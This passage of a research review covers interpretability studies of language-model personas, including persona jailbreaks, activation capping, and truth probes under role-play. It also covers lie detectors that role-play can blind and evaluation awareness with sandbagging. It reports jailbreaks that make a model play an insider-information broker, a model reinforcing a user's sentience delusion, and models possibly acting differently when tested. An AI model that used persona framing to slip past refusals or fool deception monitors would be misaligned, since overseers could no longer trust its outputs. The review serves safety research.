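| Requests to edit or refine a text | Requests to write in a particular author's voice |
| Practical how-to questions | Disclosures of emotional distress |

Coding may protect less against drift in long sessions. *ContextEcho* (2026) reports drift in long agentic-coding sessions across 23 models from 10 organizations, although the amount varied widely. It scored the models' behaviour rather than their activations, and the drift was mainly in their tone and how they described themselves. A model could change in these ways without moving far along the axis. The sessions were also much longer than 15 turns of coding help, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

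### Does drift accumulate?

A model might carry its character forward from turn to turn, with each message changing it slightly, or it might infer the character afresh for every reply. Lu and colleagues converted 15,000 user messages into embeddings, which are vectors that represent meaning, and used regression to predict the position of the model's next reply from them. The latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variance in position, but only 10% of the variance in how far the position had changed since the previous reply.

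If each message simply pushed the model from wherever it was, the message should predict the change better than the position. The results show the reverse, which favours fresh inference. The figure of 10% looks surprisingly low even so, but a simple model accounts for it. Suppose the position is a score that depends only on the latest message, plus unrelated noise. Let r be the share of variance in position that the score explains, and c the correlation between the scores of consecutive messages. Then:

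R² for the change = r(1 − c)² / [2(1 − rc)]

With r = 0.65 and c = 0.55, this gives 0.10. A correlation of that size is plausible because each conversation stays on one topic and consecutive messages tend to be similar. When they are, most of the remaining change between them is noise.

However, the regression can't rule out some accumulation. Because it combined conversations on different topics, an embedding that encodes the topic of therapy would predict a low position even if the model had arrived there gradually. The user's latest message also responds to everything the model has said before. A cleaner test would add the same practical question to conversations with different histories.

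One of Lu and colleagues' case studies comes close to that test. A jailbreak told Qwen to play a broker of insider information, and Qwen's position fell sharply. Questions about the broker's background lowered it further, while requests for explanations raised it. After enough explanations, the position returned to the assistant's normal range. Qwen had consistently complied with harmful requests before, but it now refused the next one in half of its attempts. Ordinary questions can thus restore the default, but it took several, so the earlier turns still had some influence.

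A model keeps no record of a conversation apart from its tokens and their activations, so any effect that builds up over the conversation has to work through these. According to the persona selection model, the language model infers which character to play from all the evidence in the context, and the results suggest that the latest message usually counts most. *ContextEcho* fits this reasonably well. Compacting a long session into a shorter context didn't reliably reset the drift, but one well-chosen reminder largely restored the intended manner.

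A persona assigned by a system prompt can also fade. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes earlier work in which LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself. Lu and colleagues note that the earlier study attributed this drift to declining attention to the system prompt. Their own conversations had no system prompt, so the drift they found must have another cause.

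### Activation capping

Constant steering towards the assistant would change every reply, including those that need no correction. Lu and colleagues therefore proposed *activation capping*, which acts only when a state falls too far from the assistant's end. Let v be the axis, scaled to length 1, and τ the lowest projection allowed:

h′ = h − v · min(v · h − τ, 0)

If the projection v · h is at least τ, the minimum is 0 and the state stays the same. If it is lower, the minimum is v · h − τ, so:

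h′ = h + (τ − v · h)v

v · h′ = v · h + (τ − v · h)(v · v) = τ

The last step assumes that v has unit length (v · v = 1). If v were longer, the edit would overshoot the threshold. The method sets a minimum, despite its name.

If v = (0.6, 0.8) and τ = 2.5, the state (3, −1) has a projection onto v of 1.8 − 0.8 = 1.0, which is 1.5 below τ. Capping adds 1.5v and gives (3.9, 0.2), whose projection is 2.34 + 0.16 = 2.5. The component at right angles to v stays at 3.0, so capping preserves anything the model stores there. Capping would not change the state (4, 2), because its projection of 4.0 is already above τ.

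The team set τ at the 25th percentile of projections across its role-play data, which is close to the default assistant's average. It capped eight layers in Qwen and sixteen in Llama. Harmful replies to the persona jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%, while scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence stayed roughly the same. A 60% fall from the uncapped rates reported earlier would still leave about 26% to 35% of the jailbreaks working. The team chose the layers and threshold using these same tests, so the benefit might be smaller on new jailbreaks.

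Capping also changed replies in conversations that had gone wrong without a jailbreak. In one, Qwen encouraged a user's belief that they were uncovering an AI's sentience, even after the user mentioned that their family was worried. When the team replayed the user's messages with capping, Qwen's replies were more measured and didn't reinforce the belief. Using the same messages isolates the effect of capping, but a real user would have responded differently to the new replies.

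### Distance from the assistant is not harm

A low position on the axis only moderately predicts harmful behaviour. Lu and colleagues put a model into one of 275 roles, measured its position, and then asked it a harmful question. They used 2,750 openings and followed each with 440 questions. Position correlated with the rate of harmful answers at 0.39 to 0.52, which means it accounted for 15% to 27% of the variance in that rate.

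Models near the assistant end of the axis very rarely gave harmful answers, but models far from it could be harmful or harmless. *Angel* and *demon* are about equally far away, yet the demon complied with harmful requests more often. Capping therefore pulls back harmless characters too, and a monitor based on the axis would flag a lot of innocent fiction.

A single straight line may also be too simple a description of how models represent personas. Lu and colleagues say the assumption of linearity is probably flawed, and *PersonaManifold* (2026), which uses about 2,000 personas, argues that persona representations are curved. If so, steering far along a straight line could take a model into states that no persona normally produces. That might partly explain why extreme steering yields strange prose, although nobody has shown this.

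The most direct later test compares the axis across languages. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) rebuilt the axis for Qwen3-32B in 31 languages, using 30 of the roles and 50 of the questions. The cosine similarity with the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili, and tended to be lower for languages with less text on the web.

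Sampling noise explains little of this. The directions from two independent English runs had a cosine of 0.969, and those from two Swahili runs had a cosine of 0.886. If both languages shared one true direction, noise alone would lower the cosine between English and Swahili to roughly √(0.969 × 0.886), or 0.93. Translation is harder to rule out as a cause, because a language model translated all the prompts and no human checked them.

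The difference matters for capping because English was the only language in which the model's default state lay above the English threshold. A cap set at that threshold would therefore alter ordinary replies in the other 30 languages. The difference matters less for steering. When Yoo and colleagues steered the model away from the assistant during a jailbreak, using each language's own axis raised the rate of harmful help by only 2.1 percentage points more than using the English axis did.

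The models Lu and colleagues studied were not frontier models, and they either had no reasoning training or had reasoning switched off. Yoo and colleagues' main results come from one of the same models. Those results show that the axis varies with language, but not whether it works the same way in the systems most people now use.

### What a role-played character keeps

The axis measures how far a character is from the assistant, but not which of the assistant's traits remain. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to look at the traits separately. Gemma-3-4B replied to emotional messages as itself and as four characters: a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog. It also wrote stories about characters with strong emotions. The study covered 42,500 samples. The researchers identified what features do by steering the model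 with them.

Many of the assistant's features stayed active when the model role-played a character. A feature that makes the model validate the user's feelings was active in at least 99.5% of samples for the assistant and for each of the four characters. Another, which represents being Gemma, a language model made by Google, was active in 11% to 67.7% of samples, depending on the character. In the stories, nearly all such features were active at most 2.2% of the time. Danilov and colleagues conclude that a role-played character, unlike a story character, is the assistant with something added. They report that the main findings also hold in Llama-3.1-8B.

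The comparison with stories is weaker evidence than it seems, because the assistant and the role-played characters were answering largely the same distressed users, while the story prompts had no distressed user to comfort. A feature for validating feelings would be inactive in the stories regardless of who was speaking. The Gemma feature is better evidence, because replying as a dog doesn't require information about Google's language models.

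Role-play adds a state that the researchers call *Immersive Simulation Mode*. One feature of this state was active in 7.7% of the assistant's samples, at least 90.8% of each character's samples, and every requested story. Suppressing such features made the model sound like an assistant trying to play a part. Whether immersion also changes what the model represents as true is a separate question.

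Immersion sometimes appeared when nobody had asked for a character. A second feature was active in 4.3% of the assistant's samples overall, but in 23% of those where the user expressed stress. In some of these replies, the assistant became theatrical and wrote stage directions. In longer conversations, Gemma became immersed immediately while Llama drifted into it over several turns, so whether drift accumulates may depend on the model. The results also suggest that movement along the Assistant Axis might consist of adding immersion without necessarily losing the assistant's traits.

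### Agents that do each other's jobs

In a team of AI agents, a persona includes a job. One agent may act as chief executive, another as programmer and a third as reviewer, all writing in the assistant role. In *Mind Your Own Role*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied *role overstepping*, where "role" means a job rather than the source of a message. An agent oversteps when it does work that the instructions assign to a teammate, for example when a reviewer rewrites the code instead of commenting on it.

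Their method, from October 2026, builds a vector for each job. It compares activations at the last token of the same task with and without the job's instructions, and averages the difference over many tasks. A probe trained on examples of good and overstepping behaviour estimates the probability p that the agent is overstepping. At every token the agent writes, the method applies:

h′ = h + αpv

With α = 4, an agent with p = 0.05 gets a push of 0.2v, and one with p = 0.9 gets 3.6v. Capping also adjusts its correction to the state, but only once the projection crosses a threshold.

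Yang and colleagues tested this on 1,200 software tasks in two agent systems, ChatDev and MetaGPT, after preparing the vectors and probes on a different dataset. The table shows the percentage of tasks in which at least one agent overstepped.

| Method | ChatDev with Qwen2.5-7B | MetaGPT with Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 42.67% | 25.33% |
| Examples added to the prompt | 25.92% | 18.75% |
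| Checking each reply and regenerating bad ones | 15.25% | 15.33% |
| Fine-tuning on good behaviour | 11.50% | 19.33% |
| Steering scaled by the probe | 7.75% | 7.83% |

Steering also improved the quality of the finished software by 10.0% to 11.1% and made the teams at least 1.5 times as fast. Without steering, tasks with overstepping had worse results, but the difficulty of those tasks could have caused both the overstepping and the worse results. The improvement under steering is better evidence that overstepping itself harms the results.

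The vector contains everything that the instructions change at the last token, so steering may work by strengthening the instructions in general. The result therefore doesn't show that the model has a separate representation of being a reviewer. The benefit may also be smaller for more capable models, since overstepping became less common as model size increased. But teams running on Qwen2.5-14B, the largest model compared, still overstepped in 35.8% of tasks.

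## Role-play, stories and what the model represents as true

When a model plays a character whose beliefs the default assistant would reject, such as a flat-earther, the role may change only what the model writes, or it may also change how the model internally separates true claims from false ones. Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about this. One found that a conversation reversed which claims a model's activations marked as true, while the other found that playing a historical figure barely changed those activations.

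### What a truth probe detects

A *truth probe* predicts from a model's activations whether a statement is true. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) fit a logistic probe to the state of each statement's last token and call the direction it finds the *truth direction*. They show that whether such a probe fails on negated statements depends on the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on simple facts such as "The city of Paris is in France" classified new facts of this kind almost perfectly from layer 4. But in layers 4 to 10 it reversed the labels of negated statements, so it classified the true statement "The city of Paris is not in Australia" as false. The error disappeared in the middle layers.

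"True" can also mean true in a story. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) distinguishes agreement with the real world from agreement with a context, which may be fictional. Ordinary truth probes seem to respond to both. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, 2026) trained a separate probe on Llama-3.3-70B for each of five kinds of statement, including fictional ones such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor". Each probe also worked well on the other four kinds. A high probe score therefore doesn't show that the model treats a claim as a fact about the real world.

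The same probes did little better than chance (AUROCs of about 0.55) when the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, which made false statements the expected ones. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one, so a more general direction exists, but training only on ordinary facts doesn't find it.

### Opposite day

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tracked a truth probe's output through whole conversations with Gemma 3 27B. They wrote yes/no questions and paired each with a reworded version that had the opposite answer, so "yes" was right half the time. They then gave the model each question twice, once with the reply "Yes" and once with "No", and recorded the residual stream at that word. This shows how the model represents each answer, including the one it wouldn't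 have chosen.

Their *margin score* measures how well the probe separates the two:

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

Here φ is the probe's score before its conversion to a probability, a⁺ is the factual answer to question q, and a⁻ is the other answer. With invented scores for two questions:

| Question | Factual answer | Score of factual answer | Score of other answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
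| Can sound travel through a vacuum? | No | 2.0 | −1.5 | 3.5 |
| Are you a large language model? | Yes | 1.0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |

The margin is 5.0. If a conversation changed the scores to −1.0 and 1.0 for the sound question and to 0.2 and 0.7 for the other question, the differences would be −2.0 and −0.5, and the margin would be −2.5. A negative margin means the probe scores the false answers higher than the factual ones. Adding the same amount to every score would not change the margin.

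In a preliminary test, the team told the model that it was "opposite day" and that it should answer every question with the opposite of the real answer. The prompt included two examples, one of which said that the Earth is far larger than the Sun. The model's accuracy on general science questions fell from 99.0% to 11.8%, so it was mostly following the instruction. The margin also turned negative. A probe for ethical and unethical answers reversed too, and both reversals also occurred in Qwen3 14B.

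Playing opposite day should not change what a model represents as fact. More likely, the probe had learned to detect the answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the factual one because chat training rewards factual answers. Lampinen and colleagues therefore retrained the probe on both the neutral questions and opposite-day versions of them. To do well on both, the probe had to find a direction along which factual answers score higher even when the model is supposed to give false ones. They found such a direction and used it in the rest of the study.

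### A conversation that reverses the probe

The retrained probe still reversed in longer conversations. The researchers replayed two scripts to Gemma as if it had written the assistant's part. In one, from an earlier study, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, a model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. Between turns, the researchers tested the probe on general facts and on questions about the conversation's topic.

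The margin for general facts stayed roughly the same throughout both conversations, while the margin for the topic questions became negative. The model's answers followed the same pattern:

| Questions | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General science | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
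| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

The figures show the share of factual answers. A consciousness conversation in which Gemma wrote its own replies had a similar effect, so the reversal doesn't depend on Gemma reading someone else's words.

The results for general facts stayed stable, so a long context does not simply break the probe. The change was also quick to undo. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the margin swung back and forth depending on whose turn the model was playing. When the team added a final exchange to the chakras conversation in which the model criticised its earlier replies, the margin moved much of the way back but stayed below zero.

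The answer to some of the consciousness questions, such as "Do you experience qualia?", depends on who "you" refers to. If the model is playing a conscious machine, "yes" may be the right answer about the character, just as "green" is the right answer about the eyes of the girl in Len's painting. The reversal on such a question could reflect a change in what "you" refers to rather than in how the model represents its own nature. This explanation doesn't apply to questions about the world, such as whether chakras have physical effects.

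### Stories, model size and steering

Explicit fiction had a much weaker effect. Lampinen and colleagues had the user ask for a science-fiction story, inserted a finished story as the model's reply, and tested the probe on questions about the story's subject. A story about a civilization inside the Sun changed the margin very little. A story about a language model named Gemma becoming conscious changed it somewhat more, but still much less than the conversations did.

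The team suggests that the model adapts less when the pretence is explicit. But the question after a story also comes from outside the fiction, and the model answers as the assistant that wrote it, whereas in the conversations the model is still playing the role when the question comes. To separate these explanations, researchers could replay the chakras conversation but tell the model at the start that it is a game. If the margin still reversed, being in the role would matter more than whether the pretence is explicit.

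The reversals were stronger in larger models. They were somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and largely absent in the 4-billion-parameter version, although the smallest model may just be worse at using a long context.

The main measurements were taken after the answer and can't show what caused it, so a separate steering experiment used states from just before the answer. Steering along one direction made the model more likely to answer "yes" to questions without a preceding conversation. After the chakras conversation, the same steering made it more likely to answer "no" to the chakras questions. After the consciousness conversation, it still worked as intended. A steering vector tested on short prompts can therefore have the opposite effect in a longer conversation, even if it has worked in another long one.

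### Playing people from the past

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, used characters whose mistakes are easy to specify. Their 15 main personas were ten historical figures and five period types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each persona, they collected 120 statements in each of several categories. The four main ones, with examples for Charles Darwin, were:

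| | Darwin would accept it | Darwin would reject it |
|---|---|---|
| False today | The luminiferous aether transmits light | The Sun orbits the Earth |
| True today | Species evolve by natural selection | The continents drift |

The main comparison is between false statements that were widely accepted in Darwin's time, such as that the aether exists, and false statements that had already been rejected, such as that the Sun orbits the Earth. If playing Darwin changes what the model represents as true, its representation of the first kind should shift toward true more than its representation of the second.

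They gave Llama 3.3 70B these personas in four ways. Two left the model's weights unchanged: a system prompt describing the character, and a list of first-person biographical facts that never named the character. *Persona fine-tuning* trained the model on 300 questions answered in character. *Character training* first trained the model to prefer in-character replies to its own out-of-character ones, then trained it on the character's descriptions of itself.

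For comparison, the team also studied emergent misalignment. Their main Llama version was trained on bad medical advice instead of insecure code. After that training, 6% of its answers to open-ended questions were misaligned, compared with none before.

To compare these models, the researchers put each truth probe's scores s on a common scale, using its average scores for known false and true statements:

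z = (s − mean for false) / (mean for true − mean for false)

An average false statement has a z of 0 and an average true one has a z of 1. The *lift* is the trained model's z minus the original model's, so a lift of +0.05 means a false claim moved towards "true" by a twentieth of the distance between those averages.

They also tested how committed a model was to a false claim. In the challenge test, they put the claim in the model's earlier message and had the user reply, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In the reasoning test, they asked a further question whose answer depended on the claim.

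| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Reported lift | Defended the claim when challenged | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Character training | +0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The fine-tuned personas took on the character's identity in 98.4% of their answers to questions about who they were. But they usually withdrew their claims when challenged, often while staying in character. In an example from Sturgeon and colleagues, a model fine-tuned as Darwin withdrew a claim about the aether, saying "I confess I am no physicist". By contrast, a model with emergent misalignment repeated its claim that Pol Pot's evacuation of cities was reasonable almost word for word when challenged.

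The lifts in the table are less comparable than they look. The character-training figure comes from layer 30 and measures how much more the accepted falsehoods rose than the rejected ones. At layer 56, where the team measured emergent misalignment, the character-training figure is +0.201. The emergent-misalignment figure averages only the two categories of statement that moved most (Holocaust denial and similar claims, and praise for the perpetrators of atrocities). The average across all 13 categories in the paper is only about +0.11. Emergent misalignment still stands out because medical training changed how the model represented history, but the lifts alone don't establish that it has a larger effect than character training.

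The lifts also don't track the behaviour closely. In a comparison with matched amounts of training, a model fine-tuned on Ada Lovelace had a lift of +0.17 but defended its claims only 3.3% of the time. This result supports Sturgeon and colleagues' conclusion that probes and behavioural tests can each mislead when used alone.

### Why the two studies disagree

The studies differ in nearly every choice that could affect the result.

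| | Lampinen and colleagues | Sturgeon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Where they read the state | The word "Yes" or "No" in the assistant's reply | The last token of a statement in the user's message |
| What they asked about | The topic of the conversation, including the model itself | Historical beliefs about the world |
| How they set up the frame | Several turns in which the assistant makes the claims | A prompt, biographical facts or training |
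| How they trained the probe | Chat questions, with and without opposite day | Plain statements with no chat format |
| How they scored it | The difference between two answers to one question | A position on a scale from false to true |

Sturgeon and colleagues report that their results didn't change significantly when they put the statements in the assistant's turn. This weakens what seems the most obvious explanation for the different findings, which is that the studies read the state in different places, and a model could assess a user's statement but treat its own reply as something the character asserts. Position within a message may still matter, because neither study compared a one-word answer with a full sentence.

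The way the frame is set up is a more plausible explanation. By the end of the chakras conversation, the assistant has repeatedly made the kinds of claims the questions are about. A prompt to play Darwin describes a Victorian naturalist but contains no messages in which the assistant defends the aether. The opposite-day results also suggest that examples matter, since the margin fell after the instruction and reversed after the examples. Sturgeon and colleagues could test this by having the model, as Darwin, argue for the aether over several turns before applying the probe again.

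Differences in scoring also explain some of the disagreement. Prompted personas lowered the probe's scores for every category, but least for the character's false beliefs. No falsehood moved towards "true", but the gap between truths and accepted falsehoods narrowed, which a margin score would record as a change. At layer 30, the system prompt lowered scores by 1.61 for truths the character would accept and by 0.91 for falsehoods it would accept, narrowing the gap by 0.70. But the gap between simple truths and obvious falsehoods unrelated to the character also narrowed by 0.39, so more than half of the change may come from the probe working less well in the new context.

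That possibility is realistic because the probe was trained on plain text. Sturgeon and colleagues found that such a probe separated true from false statements in Llama's chat format with an AUROC of 0.92 at layer 56, but did no better than chance at layers 24 to 30. The layer-56 results are therefore more trustworthy.

For character training, the size of the gap between accepted and rejected falsehoods at layer 56 depends heavily on how the probe is trained and calibrated. The gap was +0.201 with a probe retrained on the new model, +0.04 with the original model's probe, and +0.39 with the original probe's direction but recalculated ends of the scale. All three are positive, so the effect seems real.

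### Recovering the assistant's answer during role-play

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, come closest to connecting the two studies. They tested Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, the main models from each, along with Gemma 4 31B. Each model answered questions as itself and as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, including a flat-earther, a citizen of *Star Trek*'s Federation and a medieval physician. The false answers were therefore the models' own words, unlike the statements that Sturgeon and colleagues supplied.

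The simplest comparison sets the character's answer against the assistant's. On Llama, most existing probes distinguished the two fairly well, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94. But every false answer followed a character prompt and every true one followed an assistant prompt, so a probe could succeed by detecting which prompt was used. A second comparison removed this shortcut by placing both answers after the same character prompt. One widely used probe then fell from 0.862 to 0.438, which means it ranked false answers like the flat-earther's above true ones slightly more often than not.

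They next tested properties that a truth probe might detect instead of truth. In the *compliance* test, the true answer broke a formatting rule and the false one followed it. For example, the system message asked for a number in square brackets, the question was 7 + 6, and the two replies were "(13)" and "[11]". All but one of the existing probes ranked the false answer higher, with AUROCs between 0.03 and 0.39 on Llama. The exception was a probe that usually scored false answers above true ones.

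The researchers then trained a new probe on simple facts and on *forced-opposite* questions. In these, the system message told the model to answer "No" when the true answer was "Yes", or the reverse, and the probe had to label each answer by its factual correctness. This resembles the opposite-day training. When both answers followed the same character prompt, the new probe scored 0.976 on Llama and at least 0.900 on all three models.

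So while a model plays a character, its activations still contain information about which answer the default assistant would give. This makes the reversal in Lampinen and colleagues' conversations more puzzling, since their probe was trained similarly and the two studies shared a model. But von Klinski and colleagues used single questions, rather than conversations of several turns like those in which the reversal built up, and applied their probe to a different token, the one that closes the assistant's message. In Li and colleagues' experiments, closing tokens carried much of the information about who wrote a message. Probing the closing token in the chakras conversation would show whether the assistant's usual answer was still recoverable.

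### An opinion that stays readable

Opinions are a useful comparison because a model can argue for a view without anyone having to decide whether the view is true. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, gave six models 220 contested questions, such as whether governments should cancel student debt. They first made each model choose a side. In new conversations, they then used three framings:

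- *advocacy*, where the model had to argue for a given side
- *hypothetical*, where the user described a question someone had asked them, leaned towards one side and wanted help thinking it through
- *advice*, where the user had to make the decision themselves and leaned towards one side

All six models argued for either side at nearly full strength, and their own choice barely showed. Their choice had more influence in the other two framings, where they rarely disclosed it. When models criticised the user's view in reply to a hypothetical question, 85% of their replies did not mention that they had a view of their own.

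The team trained probes on the three models with public weights to predict whether the view in the prompt matched the model's own choice. Ministral 14B followed the user's lean closely on public policy, yet a probe identified the model's own side with 88% accuracy, against a 53% baseline. Probes trained in one framing worked in the other two, and the directions they found were similar.

This looks like the opposite of the result from the scripted argument about consciousness, where the probe's reading changed with the side the model was playing. Timing may explain the difference. Pradhan and colleagues read the state at the end of the stated view or just before the reply, before the model had argued for anything. Lampinen and colleagues read it after several turns in the role. The two studies also measured different properties, since a contested opinion has no factual answer for a truth probe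 to detect.

Steering showed that the opinion signal affects replies to hypothetical questions. Qwen3.8-27B's replies normally leaned 1.29 points towards its own side on a scale from −4 to 4. Steering against that side moved them to −1.76, while steering in a random direction at the same strength had little effect. Ministral's replies also switched sides, though about half became garbled at full strength. Steering at half strength moved them the same way and left 96% usable. Replies from the third model, Muse Glimmer, barely changed.

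The same steering had almost no effect on advocacy. Pradhan and colleagues conclude that the models don't use the signal there, but their test can't show this. They steered a model only when it had to argue against its own choice, and they steered it towards agreement with the request. The model was already arguing for the requested side at nearly the maximum score, so its score could hardly rise. Steering it towards disagreement would be a fairer test, because a model that uses the signal should then argue less well.

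### Three explanations

These results suggest three explanations for a change in a truth probe's score. The model may have *changed its belief*, in the limited sense that it now treats the claim as true whatever role it plays. The representation may be *role-bound*, so that it reflects what the current character would sincerely say while the assistant's view remains available. Or the probe may detect the *expected answer*, meaning whichever reply best fits the prompt. They make different predictions:

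| Change in the conversation | Changed belief | Role-bound | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model switches sides in an argument | Score stays the same | Score switches | Score switches |
| The model must give false answers but has no new character | Score stays the same | Score stays the same | Score switches |
| The role ends | Change persists | Change disappears | Change disappears |

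A change in the model's beliefs explains the conversation results poorly. In the scripted argument, the margin varied with the speaker, and in the chakras conversation, one exchange of self-criticism undid much of the change. The recovery was only partial, but that is at most weak evidence against a role-bound representation, because the earlier messages were still in the context and could suggest the old character.

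The expected answer explains the first opposite-day result and the failures on the compliance test. It also explains why general facts kept their margin in the long conversations, since the model was still expected to answer them correctly. It explains the retrained probe's reversals less well, because that probe had learned to rank factual answers higher even when the prompt called for false ones. But that training covered only one way of changing the expected answer, so it may not work for others.

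A role-bound representation fits most of the evidence from prompts and conversations. It would explain why the retrained probe kept working in a game where the model knowingly says false things, but failed in a conversation where the character believes them. It is also compatible with the assistant's answer staying readable at the end of a message. However, one result counts against the simple version, in which probes detect the character's beliefs. Von Klinski and colleagues told Llama to play Nora, who privately thinks 7 × 6 is 13 but need not say so. On the simple version, the probes should have ranked 13 above 42. Instead, all except the probe whose results were usually reversed ranked the right answer higher more often than chance, and several always did. A character's belief may affect these probes only when the model has to express it.

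The model with emergent misalignment was changed by training, and nobody assigned it a character, so a temporary role can't explain its lift. It also defended false claims and reasoned from them, so it is reasonable to describe this as a changed belief. Under the persona selection model that Marks and colleagues proposed, training may instead have changed the default character itself. If that character is always present, the two explanations make nearly the same predictions. They are easier to separate for character-trained models, because Sturgeon and colleagues tested those with the persona's system prompt in place, and the prompt can be removed. If the lift disappeared without it, the change would be tied to the role.

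### What this means for lie detectors

A lie is usually defined as a statement that the speaker believes to be false. Applying that definition to a model playing a character means choosing between the character's beliefs and the default assistant's. Von Klinski and colleagues use the assistant's beliefs, which they identify by what the model consistently says when it has no incentive to lie. By their definition, a model playing a flat-earther is lying when it says the Earth is flat. They chose this definition for safety reasons, because a false statement can mislead a user whatever produced it.

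That choice causes false alarms on fiction. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reports that a standard deception probe flagged many harmless examples of fiction writing. A monitor therefore needs information about the frame as well as a truth score, since the same false sentence may be appropriate in a requested novel but not in medical advice.

Role-play can also hide falsehoods from a detector. *Did you lie?* (2026) introduced a method that applies a probe to a model's yes-or-no answer about whether its last message was a lie. In von Klinski and colleagues' tests on Llama, this method's AUROC fell from 0.901 to 0.328 when both answers followed the same character prompt. The model may be answering the follow-up question as the character, who sincerely thinks the Earth is flat. On Gemma 4 31B, the method passed the compliance test and the two other tests for mistaken cues almost perfectly,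 yet scored only 0.171 with the character prompt, so those cues can't fully explain the failure.

*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) used role-play to build a lie detector. It scored lies using the difference between a model's average states when playing deceptive and honest characters. The method beat ordinary probes on three of four models. But it did much worse when a model falsely denied knowing something, because the lie and an honest denial could both read "I do not know the answer." On those identical sentences, the main role-play directions did no better than random ones in Llama and Qwen, which suggests that the role-play directions had mostly been detecting the wording. When Al Zami and colleagues set the thresholds to flag 1% of honest answers, none of the six detectors tested caught half of the lies on any model.

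Forced-opposite training is the most promising of these approaches for role-play, but its results come from single questions, with the character set by the system prompt. Lampinen and colleagues' probe, trained similarly, reversed after several turns. A detector meant for long conversations should therefore be tested on true and false answers to the same question late in a conversation, while the model is still in character.

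## Test or real use

Researchers usually test lie detectors on conversations they have staged, and a model may detect this. "This is a test" is a frame, like fiction or quotation, but it covers the whole conversation. The system prompt, the user, the files and the tool results may all be made up, and the clues that it is a test may be spread across all of them.

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognize when someone is testing it. Studies of it may report any of three findings:

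- The distinction is readable, because a probe can separate tests from real use.
- The model says that it is in a test, either in its reply or in its written reasoning.
- The model acts differently because it takes the situation to be a test.

The last finding matters most for safety, since it would mean that test results don't carry over to real use, but it is also the hardest to establish. A model that behaves better in tests may have received easier requests there, so researchers have to change how the model represents the situation while keeping the task the same.

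### A first set of probes

Asking a model whether a prompt looks like a test is a flawed method because the question itself suggests a test. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) instead trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B. They prepared six sets of training examples, partly from the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD) and partly from text written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one pair, a user asks whether the model knows it is being evaluated, and the two examples differ only in whether the assistant answers yes or no. For each set, they took a difference of means at each of the model's 80 layers, which gave 480 probes.

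For each training set, the team kept the layer whose probe had the highest AUROC on SAD prompts that resemble either tests or real use. These scores ranged from 0.642 to 0.829. The probe that transferred best to other collections scored 0.816, compared with 0.584 for prompt length alone and 0.517 for random directions. The comparison somewhat favours the probe, because the team chose its layer using the same prompts.

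The team then applied this probe to four datasets for studying deception. It classified as test-like 100% of the prompts about insider trading, 94% of those about *sandbagging* (deliberate underperformance), 81% of the role-playing prompts, and 37% of the short, realistic prompts. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that such tests already look artificial to models. That is plausible, but elaborate staged scenarios also differ from ordinary requests in length and subject, which could also affect the probe's classifications.

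Steering with the probes had almost no effect. Llama answered 58.6% of questions about hazardous knowledge correctly, but only 15.6% when told to underperform. The team measured how much of the lost accuracy an intervention restored:

recovery = (steered accuracy − 15.6) / (58.6 − 15.6)

The probes recovered less than 5%, or about two percentage points. Adding a sentence to the prompt to suggest that the model was in deployment recovered 83%, so the probes' directions, at the strengths tested, didn't reproduce the effect of that sentence. Some sparse-autoencoder features recovered up to 25%, but a feature for Japanese emoticons recovered about 22%, which suggests that much of the gain had nothing to do with recognizing a test.

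### Thirty-five open models

Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) applied similar probes to 35 open-weight models in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*. The best layer for probing was at a median depth of 0.46, where 1 is the last layer, and they conclude that models encode the distinction early.

The median is weak support for that conclusion, because it would be about 0.5 if the best layer's position were random. In the paper's results, 15 of 36 runs peak past the midpoint. Qwen3-8B peaks at layer 20 with reasoning off and at layer 4 with reasoning on, although both runs use the same weights. The best layers had AUROCs between 0.60 and 0.86, but for most models the average over all layers was within 0.05 of guessing. Picking the best of several dozen layers probably accounts for part of each best-layer score.

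Nayan and colleagues also asked 37 models directly whether transcripts came from tests. Twenty-four did better than chance, and the best, Qwen3-14B, reached an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. Instruction tuning helped more than size did. Models' probe scores barely correlated with how well they answered (−0.11), so finding the distinction in a model with a probe doesn't imply that the model can report it.

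Across 35 models, average compliance with harmful requests was 18.0% with the original wording, 13.2% when the prompt mentioned a grader, and 12.2% when the prompt said that the situation was real. If models were careful only when observed, telling them that the situation was real should have raised compliance.

### A signal that begins before chat training

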